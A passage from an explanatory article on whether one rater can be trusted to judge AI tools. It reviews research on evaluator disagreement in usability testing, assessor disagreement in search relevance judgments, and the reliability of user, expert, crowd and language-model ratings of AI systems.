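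Their alternative is to have a second group rate the same items, then divide the agreement between the two groups by, roughly, the typical agreement within them. If agreement is 0.40 inside each group and 0.38 between them, the result is 0.95. Individuals disagree a lot, but the two groups see the items in nearly the same way, so their averages can be trusted more than you would expect from 0.40. However, this takes two panels, and many evaluations of AI tools don't have the budget for even a second person.

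A cut-off also means little unless we know whether it applies to one rater or to an average. The creativity ratings that Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender collected had an alpha of 0.25 between individuals, which is below every threshold above. The average of 12 ratings, which they used to compare the AI models, had a reliability of 0.80. The individual figure is the one that applies to a single-rater evaluation, because there are no other ratings to average.

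## Usability experiments in which several evaluators judged the same interface

Usability researchers have compared evaluators since at least 1990, mostly by the problems they list rather than the scores they give. In a typical experiment, several people inspect the same interface, or watch the same users working with it, and each lists whatever gets in a user's way. Their lists usually differ a lot, which researchers call the evaluator effect.

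In *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) asked people to check interfaces against nine design principles. Single evaluators found only 20% to 51% of the problems, so Nielsen and Molich argued for combining the findings of several evaluators. But people who explore an interface for themselves may report different problems only because they looked at different parts of it.

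### Four evaluators and the same videotapes

In *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators videotapes of the same four usability tests. Working separately, the evaluators found 93 problems in total. All four found 20% of the problems, while 46% were each found by only one evaluator. These shares imply that the average evaluator found roughly half of the 93.

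Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the combined list. No problem appeared in all four top tens. Eleven problems appeared in more than one, but four of those eleven had each been spotted on the tapes by only one or two evaluators. An evaluator working alone could therefore easily miss a problem that other evaluators would rank among the worst.

Evaluators noticed severe problems more reliably than minor ones. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that 41% of the severe problems were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. More than half of the severe problems were still missed by at least one evaluator.

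### Any-two agreement

The share of problems that everyone finds tends to fall as more evaluators join, so it's a poor way to compare studies of different sizes. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, used any-two agreement instead, which is the Jaccard index applied to two evaluators' lists of problems:

any-two agreement = problems both evaluators found / problems at least one of them found

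If one evaluator lists 14 problems, another lists 17, and 10 are on both lists, there are 14 + 17 − 10 = 21 different problems, and agreement is 10/21, or 48%. With more than two evaluators, researchers calculate this for every pair and take the average.

Kappa doesn't work when evaluators look for usability problems, as Lewis and Sauro explain in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*. It requires a count of the items that both people rejected. We can get that count when they classify a fixed set of sources, but nobody can count the usability problems that both missed. Any-two agreement has no published standard error, so studies usually report it without a margin of error.

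Researchers can't calculate the percentage of all problems that each evaluator found, because the true total is unknown. Instead, they have to use the number of problems that the evaluators found between them as the total. Sauro points out in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* that a lone evaluator always scores 100% on this measure. Two evaluators with lists of equal length would each score at least 50%, even if their lists had no problems in common.

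### How large the effect is

Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of three common methods: inspecting an interface against design principles, working through a task step by step to predict where users will struggle, and watching users who think aloud. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Disagreement appeared among novices and among experienced evaluators, for simple and complex systems, and for minor and severe problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen concluded that a thinking-aloud study with one evaluator shouldn't be treated as an authoritative account of an interface's problems.

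Some of the lowest agreement comes from Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE), a series in which professional teams independently evaluate the same product. In the first, CUE-1, four teams tested a desktop calendar. Sauro counts 162 reported problems, only one of which was found by all four teams, and puts agreement between pairs of teams at about 4%. Critics objected that the teams had chosen their own methods, tasks and users, so the differences didn't come only from the evaluators. The lack of control was realistic for Molich's purpose, which was to show what clients get in practice.

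Sauro collected 33 results, including those from CUE, and found a median agreement of 27%, ranging from 4% to 75%. In studies where evaluators watched the same participants, the median was 59%. Giving evaluators the same material therefore seems to increase agreement a lot, although the two groups of studies also differed in other ways.

The 59% is probably too high. It comes from nine results, three of them from a single paper with only two evaluators per product and five videos in all. *Is What You See What You Get?*, a later article by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, added two results from CUE-9 and gave a new average of 48%. Most of the apparent drop comes from comparing the old median with the new mean. When both are recalculated from the published figures, the mean falls from 52% to 48% and the median from 59% to 42%.

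Sauro and colleagues also ran a new experiment, in which four evaluators watched 16 videos of people booking a flight on the United Airlines website while thinking aloud. For a follow-up, Sauro, Atkins and Lewis, in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, showed the same evaluators 24 silent videos of other people doing the task. The results of both are close to those from 1998:

| Experiment | Different problems | Found by all four | Found by only one | Any-two agreement |
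|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and colleagues, 1998 | 93 | 20% | 46% | 42% |
| United Airlines, thinking aloud | 38 | 18% | 47% | 41% |
| United Airlines, silent | 29 | 14% | 48% | 34% |

Agreement was similar or lower in larger groups of evaluators. In *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006), 44 people watched the same ten-minute recording, and agreement was 37% for all problems and 50% for severe ones. In CUE-9, reported in *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed videos of five people using a website. Nine watched moderated sessions and ten watched unmoderated ones. On average, each professional reported about a third of the problems their group found, and any-two agreement was about 30% in both groups.

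Hertzum and Jacobsen blame the effect on vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. The United Airlines videos contain examples of all three. The task didn't specify a class of seat, so it was unclear whether a participant who searched for first-class seats had run into a usability problem. One evaluator reported that the label "Recommended Flights" was confusing, although no participant had mentioned it. Clearer instructions would presumably have prevented some of these disagreements, but Hertzum and Jacobsen don't think the effect can be eliminated.

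The raters in Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold's benchmark of document tools worked alone and with even less control. A second rater might well have missed that PDF.ai made it unclear how to start a new chat, and noticed a different fault. The faults they listed may all be real, but a short list is weak evidence that a tool has few faults.

### Who decides that two problems match

To calculate any-two agreement, someone must first decide which descriptions refer to the same problem. In the United Airlines study, one evaluator wrote "Filters reset after choosing first flight" and another wrote a longer sentence about filters resetting on the return flight. These were easy to match. Two of the evaluators also merged a complaint about a cluttered insurance page with one about where the flight details appeared, though these were less obviously the same problem.

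Deciding which problems count as the same can change the measured agreement considerably. Suppose two evaluators each list ten problems. If a strict judge finds four matches, the lists contain 16 different problems and agreement is 4/16, or 25%. If a more lenient judge finds six matches, the lists contain 14 different problems and agreement is 6/14, or 43%. Sauro found that only one of the studies in his compilation had defined what counted as a match.

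In a 2008 study by Hornbæk and Frøkjær, fifty novice evaluators ran usability tests and then compared the resulting problems, both individually and in teams. Ten experts independently compared the same problems. Agreement was about 40%, and the size of the evaluator effect was similar whoever did the matching. But the individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were alike, so two judges can reach the same percentage by matching different pairs of problems.

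In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), Hornbæk and Frøkjær gave 52 novices the same set of descriptions and one of four matching techniques, such as grouping problems that had similar solutions. The techniques produced different numbers of groups with different contents. Working together may not remove these differences. Hornbæk and Frøkjær's first study suggested that discussing matches in teams improved agreement, but *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined in individual vs. collaborative settings* (2020), a later experiment with 45 novices, found no significant difference between people who merged lists alone and those who worked in pairs.

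Hornbæk and Frøkjær argue that there may be no single correct way to match usability problems, and that comparing problems is better understood as a way of making sense of them. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for agreement between evaluators. But the evaluator effect remains, because agreement was far from complete whichever group did the matching.

### Different findings as a benefit

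Some researchers see the differences between evaluators' problem lists as useful. Most usability tests are meant to improve a product, and a team fixing problems gains more from two different lists than from two identical ones. Capra found that adding a second evaluator increased the number of severe problems identified by 34%.

Newcomers can find usability problems that experts miss. In *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, Sauro asked two experts, each with more than 30 years' experience, and two newcomers to review two car-rental websites. Together they found 22 problems. The best expert and the best newcomer each found 68% of them, and the newcomers found six that both experts had missed. One newcomer expected to find extras such as a child seat under "see car details", but the site offered them on the next page. Sauro recommends dividing a fixed amount of time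 among several evaluators instead of giving it all to one.

Sauro also worries about false alarms. A problem that only one expert reports may be a subtle fault that the others missed, or it may never trouble a real user. Even agreement among experts doesn't prove that a problem is real, because they can all be wrong.

The argument for variety is good when evaluators pool their lists of problems, but a lone evaluator has no other lists to combine. It also applies less well to comparisons. If one person lists three problems with ChatPDF and another lists six with Humata, the difference may come entirely from the evaluators.

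### Listing problems and giving scores

Low agreement between evaluators' lists of problems doesn't prove that usability scores are equally unreliable, because listing and scoring involve different judgments. To list a problem, an evaluator has to notice it and decide that it matters. To give a score, the evaluator has to weigh everything they noticed and choose a point on a scale. Two evaluators might notice different faults and both give a 3, or notice the same faults and give a 2 and a 4.

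Severity ratings are closer to scores, because several people rate the same problem on the same scale. They also vary widely. In CUE-9, about 24% to 30% of the problems that several professionals reported were rated "critical" by one person and "minor" by another.

There is less research on overall usability scores from experts. In *Interrater Reliability of mHealth App Rating Measures*, Powell and colleagues had six reviewers assess ten depression apps and ten smoking-cessation apps. Most of the measures had poor inter-rater reliability. The reviewers tended to agree more on factual matters, such as whether an app encrypted its data, than on matters of interpretation, such as ease of use.

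Surprisingly, however, the most reliable measure overall was a subjective one, how interactive an app was and how much feedback it gave. Powell and colleagues suggest that reviewers could judge this from the app as a whole, whereas a reviewer in a hurry could overlook a specific feature. For example, checking whether an app has a privacy policy is reliable only if every reviewer finds the policy, even though the check sounds more objective.

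*Examining Predictors of Real-World User Engagement with Self-Guided eHealth Interventions* argues that raters with proper training and defined criteria can reach sufficient agreement. *Practical Usability Rating by Experts (PURE)* (2016) describes a method that relies on such training. Teams of trained evaluators rated tasks in three software products, and their inter-rater reliability ranged from modest to strong. In a test by the research firm MeasuringU, four evaluators with an hour's training had an average correlation of 0.5, and more experienced teams agreed more closely.

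If 0.5 is a fair estimate of one evaluator's reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.67 for the average of two evaluators and 0.80 for four. These figures are useful only for comparing products that the same people rated, because differences in strictness between evaluators don't affect a correlation. They suggest that a trained expert's usability score is informative, but that half of its variance comes from something other than differences between the tasks or products.

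Scores from users vary too. *Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?* (Molich, Chattratichart and colleagues, 2010) describes CUE-8, a study in which 15 professional teams measured the usability of the car-rental website Budget.com. All the teams used the same five tasks but recruited their own participants and chose their own procedures. Seven teams used the standard System Usability Scale. Four of them reported averages between 73 and 80 out of 100, and the other three between 62 and 66. A typical website scores about 68, so Budget.com was above average in four teams' results and below average in the other three.

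Individual scores were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 11 to 22 points between participants within each team. The average gap between the two groups of teams was about 13 points, so replacing one participant with another could easily make more difference than changing teams. A person who fills in the questionnaire alone gives one of these individual scores.

CUE-8 also shows that timing and counting don't automatically solve the problem. For the car-rental task, the teams reported times from 108 to 451 seconds and success rates from 21% to 98%. Ten teams included time spent on failed attempts, and some included time spent reading the instructions. One team's software recorded a successful rental in zero seconds, though the teams agreed that even a practised expert would need at least 50 seconds.

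Six of the 15 CUE-8 teams reported similar times for all five tasks, and teams with similar methods often got similar results. Molich and colleagues caution that CUE-8 wasn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the variation came from the evaluators. Still, a reader needs to know who the participants were, when timing started and what counted as success before trusting a task time more than an opinion.

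### What generative tools add

The experiments with videotapes worked because every evaluator saw the same events. This is harder to arrange when evaluators try a generative AI tool themselves. If two of them type the same prompt, one may get a good answer and the other a bad one, so their scores can differ even if they would have agreed about each answer.

Researchers can partly separate the two causes by having both evaluators score the same recorded sessions, because disagreement about a recording can't come from different outputs. If the evaluators agree well on the recordings but poorly after using the tool themselves, likely explanations include variable outputs and differences in what each person tried. Recordings can't completely replace hands-on testing because they give less idea of what the tool is like to use.

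Variable outputs also make a low usability score harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026), Park, Dillmann and colleagues reviewed the plans, notes and logs from four studies they had run between January 2024 and September 2025 to find out what had made the studies hard to run and interpret. Two tested voice assistants for cars, built on GPT-4o, and two tested image-generation tools for designers, one of them a paper prototype.

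In one of the car studies, participants filled in the System Usability Scale and then answered interview questions. The interviews showed that hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), delays and unexpected changes in the assistant's responses had often influenced the scores. In the study of a working image tool, designers could sketch what they wanted as well as describe it. Some gave the sketching tasks low marks because the resulting images were incoherent, though the way the sketching worked may not have caused the problem.

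An image might be irrelevant because the interface didn't make clear how to sketch an instruction, the model produced a poor image from a clear sketch, or the system recognised the shapes but didn't capture the idea behind them. The third is a failure of intent match, but it can also lower the usability score. Each cause needs a different fix, and a single score doesn't distinguish between them.

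Park and colleagues regard this as a gap in conventional usability questionnaires, which they say assume that systems behave fairly consistently. Whether the score is wrong depends on its purpose. The ISO definition of usability includes effectiveness, so a driver who gets a false answer has good reason to give the whole product a low score. The same score would mislead a designer who wanted to know whether the buttons and menus worked.

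To trace the causes, Park and colleagues recommend logging hallucinations and delays, combining questionnaires with interviews, and asking participants after each task whether the output matched what they intended. A lone rater can do much of this by saving each output and writing down the reason for each mark. Park and colleagues show that the problem occurs, but they draw on their own reflections on four studies and don't estimate how many points hallucinations or delays usually take off a score.

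### How ratings change with experience

A usability score also depends on how long the rater has used the tool. *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 professional usability evaluators through five sessions over three weeks. The evaluators used two AI assistants to look for problems in videos. The researchers designed one assistant to resemble a novice evaluator and the other an experienced one, varying how many suggestions each made and how accurate its responses were.

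Ratings of efficiency and trust were high in the first session, fell in the second, and recovered from the third session onwards. Kuang and colleagues attribute the early ratings to a novelty effect, in which people respond to something partly because it's new. Many participants also watched each video twice at first, but over time more of them watched it only once.

Participants didn't notice the difference in expertise between the assistants until the second session, but they eventually rated the experienced assistant as significantly more efficient and trustworthy. Someone who tested both assistants for only one session could have concluded that they were equally good. The study had only 12 participants, so the exact timing may not apply to other tools.

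Experience with similar products matters too. In one of their car studies, Park and colleagues didn't screen participants for experience with voice assistants. When participants were unsure what to do, they used the commands they would give a typical home assistant, which made it hard to tell whether the new design or their old habits had caused the trouble. Park and colleagues recommend asking about prior experience and letting people try a system before the scored tasks begin.

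Practice can make people much faster even on a conventional website. Two of the CUE-8 teams asked participants to repeat the car-rental tasks for other airports at the end of the session, and the repeated tasks often took less than half as long. Similarly, someone who tests five AI tools in a row will probably write better prompts for the fifth than for the first, so the order could affect which tool seems easiest to use.

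## Experiments in which the same results were judged again for intent match

The best evidence for relying on a single judge comes from research on search engines. Since the 1960s, researchers have compared search systems using test collections. Each collection contains a fixed set of documents, a set of search topics, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Judging relevance is much like judging intent match, although test collections usually treat a document as relevant if it is about the right subject. One person typically makes all the judgments for a topic.

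The best-known collections come from TREC, a series of workshops organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Banks, Over and Zhang report that in the 1990s, retired information analysts proposed topics, research groups ran their systems on fifty of them, and NIST pooled the top 100 documents from each system. The analyst who had proposed the topic then judged the pool.

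### Voorhees's experiment

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether it mattered who the assessor was. For each topic in the TREC-4 collection, two more assessors independently judged up to 200 documents that the topic's author had judged relevant and up to 200 that the author had judged irrelevant, sampled at random if there were more. There were 14 assessors in total, according to a NIST slide.

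The assessors often disagreed. Voorhees measured the overlap between two assessors as the number of documents both judged relevant, divided by the number that at least one judged relevant (the Jaccard index). The overlap with the topic's author was 0.42 for one set of extra judgments and 0.49 for the other.

Voorhees then ranked the TREC-4 systems using different combinations of judgments, such as the author's for one topic and another assessor's for the next. She compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

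tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and the mean was 0.938. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so switching assessors reversed the order of only about 16 pairs (3%) on average.

Later papers give different figures for this experiment. For example, a summary table in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890. The figure of 0.938 appears on a NIST slide about the experiment and in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012). The 2012 paper re-analyses Voorhees's data and also quotes her overlaps as 0.421 and 0.494.

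Those overlaps are correct for the documents that all three people judged, but they are probably too high for the whole pool. The extra assessors saw about 91% of the documents the author had called relevant and only 14% of the rest. They therefore had little chance to accept documents the author had rejected, and accepting them would have lowered the overlap. After correcting for this, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates overlaps of 0.295 and 0.350.

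### Why the rankings barely changed

The main reason is that the same person judged every system's results for a given topic. An assessor's severity therefore largely cancelled out in comparisons between systems, even though different people judged different topics.

An assessor's judgments could still favour one system, for instance if the assessor interpreted a topic in an unusual way that matched that system's results. But each system's final score was an average over 48 topics, which were split among several assessors, so an interpretation that helped a system on one topic was unlikely to help it on most of the others.

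With the illustrative variances from earlier, if one rater scores two equally good tools on 48 prompts, the difference between the tools' average scores has a standard deviation of 0.47 points. If 14 raters split the prompts evenly and each scores both tools on their own prompts, the standard deviation falls to 0.23 with the same total number of scores.

The two raters who divided the document tools between them in the opening benchmark could have used this design by dividing the prompts instead. Each rater would have scored all five tools on half the prompts. Both would have had to learn every tool, but the total number of answers to score would have stayed the same.

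Voorhees's result is weaker support for the benchmark's literature search, in which one person judged the results of a single question. The result also applies only to comparisons between systems. Voorhees emphasises in her slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes, and Consensus's count of 14 usable sources is an absolute score.

Even with a tau of 0.938, some comparisons can be unreliable, because systems with nearly equal scores can easily swap places without lowering tau much. People comparing AI tools often want to choose between two that are nearly equal. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* mentions two further exceptions from other studies. In simulations, lenient assessors disrupted the rankings while strict ones didn't. In a TREC exercise on finding legal documents, where people had worked closely with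 the systems, correcting the assessors' errors greatly changed the relative scores. The legal exercise may be closer to the case of AI tools, which a person usually steers with prompts.

### The 2025 repetition

Modern test collections differ from TREC-4 in ways that could make relying on one assessor riskier, so Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment with a popular collection from 2019. Its 43 topics are queries from Bing's logs, and its documents are short passages, which assessors grade on a four-point scale from non-relevant to perfectly relevant. Unlike TREC-4 topics, the queries have no written explanation of what the searcher wanted.

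Eight academics who study search systems made the new judgments, with two assigned to each query. They graded every passage that the original assessor had judged at least related to the query, and a sample of the others. Each person graded 1,125 passages on average.

Parry and colleagues report an agreement of 0.15 and a tau of 0.897. This tau means about 5% of the pairs of systems changed order, so the ranking was again fairly stable. Tau was only slightly lower, at 0.879, when they used none of the original judgments.

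The 0.15 is harder to interpret. It seems to be the average overlap on the four-point scale, and people match less often when they have four grades. When Parry and colleagues merged the grades into relevant and non-relevant, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.48, similar to Voorhees's. The four-grade figures may also contain a mistake, because the reported overlap is identical to Cohen's kappa for all four groups of queries (0.12, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.19). Only kappa subtracts chance agreement, so it would be surprising for the two to match every time.

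The new annotators agreed more with each other than with the original assessors. With two grades, kappa was 0.34 to 0.47 between new annotators and 0.28 to 0.31 when the original assessor was included. The new annotators had similar jobs and the same instructions, which may have led them to read the queries in similar ways. If so, a second rater from the same research team could make the scores look more reliable than a second rater from elsewhere would.

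### Can a system overfit one person's reading?

Most of the ranking was stable, but some modern systems moved a lot, mainly those that used large language models or had learned from their outputs. For example, systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a traditional keyword search fell significantly in rank under the new judgments.

Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have overfitted the collection, becoming good at predicting its particular judgments rather than relevance in general. The original assessor's reading of a query is one of several plausible ones. Researchers have tested systems against the same judgments for years, kept the designs that scored well, and used successful systems to train new ones. This process can favour the assessor's reading even if no system is trained directly on the judgments. A system that benefited from it should do worse when other equally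 qualified people judge the results.

To see how much search systems could still improve, Parry and colleagues ranked the passages by the new annotators' average grades, as a search system might, and scored that ranking against the original judgments. The ranking scored 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the best passages near the top of the first ten results. The best search systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored much higher than 0.81 would be predicting the original assessors' opinions better than other people can, which might not help anyone else.

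The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for overfitting is indirect. Parry and colleagues think GPT-4o most likely fell because the order in which such models receive the passages influences them, rather than because of overfitting. RankZephyr, a smaller model that learned from larger language models, often rose in rank under the new judgments, though overfitting would have made it fall. No system has yet scored above the human level of 0.81.

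A comparison that one person runs once is much less prone to this overfitting, because the developers haven't seen the scores. The risk grows if the comparison becomes a standard benchmark and developers keep adjusting their tools to please the same rater. A rater can cause a similar problem by rewriting the prompts until a favourite tool does well.

### What happens when nobody describes the need

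Parry and colleagues asked their annotators to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined someone whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who only needed to know which types were linked to the condition, and rejected almost every passage. Agreement on this query was close to chance (kappa = 0.06).

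People can also agree on what a searcher needs but disagree about what meets that need. Two annotators thought somebody who typed "is cdg airport in main paris" wanted to know how far Charles de Gaulle airport is from the city. One gave partial credit to passages that only mentioned that the airport was near Paris, while the other gave them none, and kappa was 0.08. For the query "do goldfish grow", some passages gave useful information but referred to the fish only as "it" or "they". Some annotators rejected these passages because they didn't make sense on their own.

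A written description of the need should prevent some of these disagreements, but it's unclear how many. Parry and colleagues chose three queries on which agreement had been low, medium and high, wrote two descriptions for each, and had half of the annotators use each description. Agreement was still much lower on the difficult query than on the medium one, and in several cases people agreed closely even with different descriptions. Parry and colleagues concluded that the ambiguity of the query matters most. However, they tested only three queries and didn't compare the same query with and without a description.

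In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft had GPT-4, rather than a person, label 3,000 TREC documents using 32 versions of the instructions. Including the topic author's detailed account of what counted as relevant raised agreement with the human assessors (kappa) by 0.06 on average, and a shorter description raised it by 0.01. They suggest that the gains were small because GPT-4 already had a lot of information about these public topics. A person who doesn't know the subject might benefit more.

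Voorhees's assessors had both kinds of description, averaging about 85 words per topic in total, but their judgments still overlapped by less than half. Describing the need is worthwhile because it tells readers which need the rater had in mind, but a second rater is still needed.

### The searcher's judgment and the observer's

All these assessors judged whether a document met somebody's need, but some knew that need better than others. Thomas and colleagues consider the person who had the need the best judge, and count any disagreement with that person as an error. At Bing, they collected these opinions from employees, contractors and members of the public, who marked results as good, neutral or bad during their ordinary searches. This produced about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other.

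The team then checked how often labels from other people and from GPT-4 favoured the same result as the searcher. Compared with Bing's typical crowd workers, its best crowd workers, who had more training and closer supervision, were 19% more accurate. Microsoft employees who worked on search quality were 24% more accurate, and GPT-4 was 28% more accurate. Bing had been using language models for most of these measurements since late 2022, so this is an early result from a model that is now very old.

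The results suggest that observers can get better at judging other people's intent through training and experience. Thomas and colleagues published only relative accuracy, so the results don't show how accurate the observers were in absolute terms. GPT-4 also had an advantage because the team chose the instructions that made its judgments best match the searchers' own opinions.

Adding more observers doesn't help if they all misunderstand the searcher in the same way. Suppose somebody types a bank's name to open its website. An observer who thinks the searcher wants information about the bank may rate a news article as highly as the home page. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend checking labels against a smaller set of opinions from real searchers.

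A searcher can also judge the same result differently at different times. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Scholer and others in which assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time. The searcher has better information about the need than an observer does, but it's still useful to have them judge some results twice.

### Users, experts and an automatic rater

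Judging a whole conversation is harder than judging one search result, because the user's needs can change partway through. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five AI health coaches about a problem they had chosen, such as poor sleep. After each conversation, the user answered 19 questions about the coach on a five-point scale. Three professional coaches then read all 155 transcripts and answered the same questions, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

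Srinivas and colleagues averaged the three experts' ratings and calculated an intraclass correlation for each pair of sources:

| Subject of the questions | Experts and users | Gemini and users | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability of the chatbot | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Working relationship with the coach | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Motivational style | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

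The experts' ratings were a moderately good guide to the users' opinions, except on motivational style. A single expert would probably have matched the users less well than the average of three did.

Srinivas and colleagues conclude that agreement was highest on goal setting, which they regard as more objective than the other qualities. Gemini did agree with users most on goal setting, but the experts agreed with users slightly more on usability than on goal setting. So these results don't show that human observers are generally better at judging objective qualities than subjective ones.

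Experts and users may also value different things. The professional coaches Srinivas and colleagues interviewed while designing the study said a coach should understand why a client wants to reach a goal. But users were less satisfied with AI coaches that explored their motivation, after the analysis accounted for other qualities. This may be because the AI coach that asked most about motivation also asked too many questions in general. An expert could still credit it for good coaching practice in a conversation that annoyed the user.

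Users also differed from one another. Of those with moderate or extensive experience of chatbots, 29% ranked the most directive coach first, but none of the less experienced users did. This could be chance, since the less experienced group had only seven people, judging by the percentages. But someone who reviews AI tools has probably used many of them, and may like a style that newcomers don't.

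### Testing a research assistant with real users

Intent is especially hard for an observer to judge when a tool tries to adapt to one person. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) presents MyScholarQA, a research assistant built to adapt to its user. It reads papers a researcher has chosen and writes a profile of their interests. When the researcher asks a question, it suggests ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on a particular method, and then writes a report.

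The team first tested MyScholarQA on invented users, which they created by combining research questions with sets of published papers. A language model scored the outputs on measures such as accuracy and whether citations supported the claims. MyScholarQA did well; for example, its profiles accurately reflected the cited papers 97% of the time.

Then 21 computer scientists used the assistant in 90-minute interviews. Each chose their own papers and asked three questions. They were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. Balepur and colleagues examined the other 27% and identified nine common faults that their earlier measures had missed. Of the complaints about suggestions, 44% were that they were too narrow and 24% that they strayed from the purpose of the question. Some profiles wrongly applied a detail from one paper to all of the person's work.

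An observer might not recognise these as faults. A suggestion to concentrate on one method can look sensible to someone who knows only the question, but the person who asked may want a broad overview. A profile can describe the papers accurately and still misrepresent the researcher who chose them, because participants could choose papers they hadn't written.

Balepur and colleagues next tested whether language models could predict the complaints. For each fault, they matched every output a user had disliked with two the same user had liked, one similar in style. A judge that always answered "liked" would therefore be right two-thirds of the time. Four language models, given six examples and the same material the user had seen, never did significantly better than that.

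This is good evidence that those models, with those instructions, couldn't reliably predict what these users wanted. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other models or instructions might work better, though changing the number of examples didn't help much. They didn't ask human observers to make the same predictions, so we don't know whether a colleague of the user would have done better.

Users are the best authority on what they wanted, but they too may misjudge what a tool produced or how much it will help. MyScholarQA highlighted the parts of a report that followed each suggestion. When nothing was highlighted for a suggestion, some participants assumed that the report didn't cover it, even if the highlighting had failed. Participants also had to predict how useful a report would be for work they hadn't done yet.

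### How well observers agree about a conversation

Müller and colleagues tested whether observers who read the same conversation agree about it. They used 200 text chats in which one participant recommended a film to the other. Researchers often use these chats to develop and test AI recommendation systems, but both participants were human, so the study's results may not apply directly to conversations with an AI tool.

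Müller and colleagues recruited 124 crowd workers in December 2025 and January 2026. Each worker read ten chats, one of which was deliberately poor, and rated each on 18 qualities from 1 to 5 while imagining themselves as the person looking for a film. The team dropped submissions from workers who failed attention checks, missed the poor chat or finished unrealistically fast. That left 1,053 sets of ratings, four to eight for each chat.

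These are some of their estimates of reliability:

| Quality | One rating | Average of about five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of recommendations | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Understanding of the user | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Ease of use | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Of the 18 qualities, "understanding" is the closest to intent match and "ease of use" the closest to usability. For both, differences between the chats accounted for about a quarter of the variance in one person's rating. The rest came from other sources, such as the rater's severity or a passing reaction. Averaging about five ratings made the scores much more dependable, though none of the 18 qualities reached 0.75, the level that Müller and colleagues consider good.

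Low reliability also limits validity. In classical measurement theory, a score can't correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. One observer's rating of satisfaction could therefore correlate at most about 0.55 with how satisfied the person in the chat really was. An average of five ratings could reach 0.83. Müller and colleagues didn't have the participants' own opinions, so they couldn't measure the real correlations, which could be far below these limits.

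Some of the low figures may be due to the choice of chats. Reliability depends partly on how much the items differ, and humanness probably doesn't vary much when every recommender is a person. Ratings of very good and very bad AI tools might be more reliable. The figures also measure how well a single rating distinguishes between chats. A comparison of tools would normally average ratings over many chats for each tool, which removes some of the error but not the effect of a lone rater's personal preferences.

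### The puzzling zeros

Müller and colleagues also report a second reliability coefficient, the one-way intraclass correlation, which is zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute the zeros to differences in severity, but their formulas don't support that explanation.

The reliabilities in the table come from a model that estimates severity separately:

single-rating reliability = chat variance / (chat variance + severity variance + residual variance)

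The one-way model has no severity term, so differences in severity become part of the residual variance:

one-way coefficient = chat variance / (chat variance + residual variance including severity)

Both formulas divide the chat variance by the total variance. Suppose the total is 1.0, with 0.30 from the chats, 0.20 from severity and 0.50 from everything else. The first formula gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50) = 0.30, and the second gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70) = 0.30. The estimates could differ a little because the raters didn't all read the same chats, but not by nearly enough to explain a drop from 0.30 to zero.

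Krippendorff's alpha supports the same conclusion. It counts differences in severity between raters as disagreement, so it would also have been close to zero if those differences had been much larger than the differences between chats. Instead it ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, close to the single-rating reliabilities. On transparency, the only quality for which neither coefficient was zero, both coefficients and alpha were 0.22.

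The zeros may come from a problem in fitting the one-way model, though only a re-analysis of the data could confirm that. Until then, 0.12 to 0.30 is the better estimate of how reliable one rating was. Reliability this low justifies Müller and colleagues' advice against relying on a single rater, but single ratings may still contain some information.

### One impression behind many scores

The 18 qualities were less distinct than the questionnaire suggests. Müller and colleagues averaged the ratings for each chat and looked at which qualities rose and fell together. Thirteen of them formed three closely related groups:

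- satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness
- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

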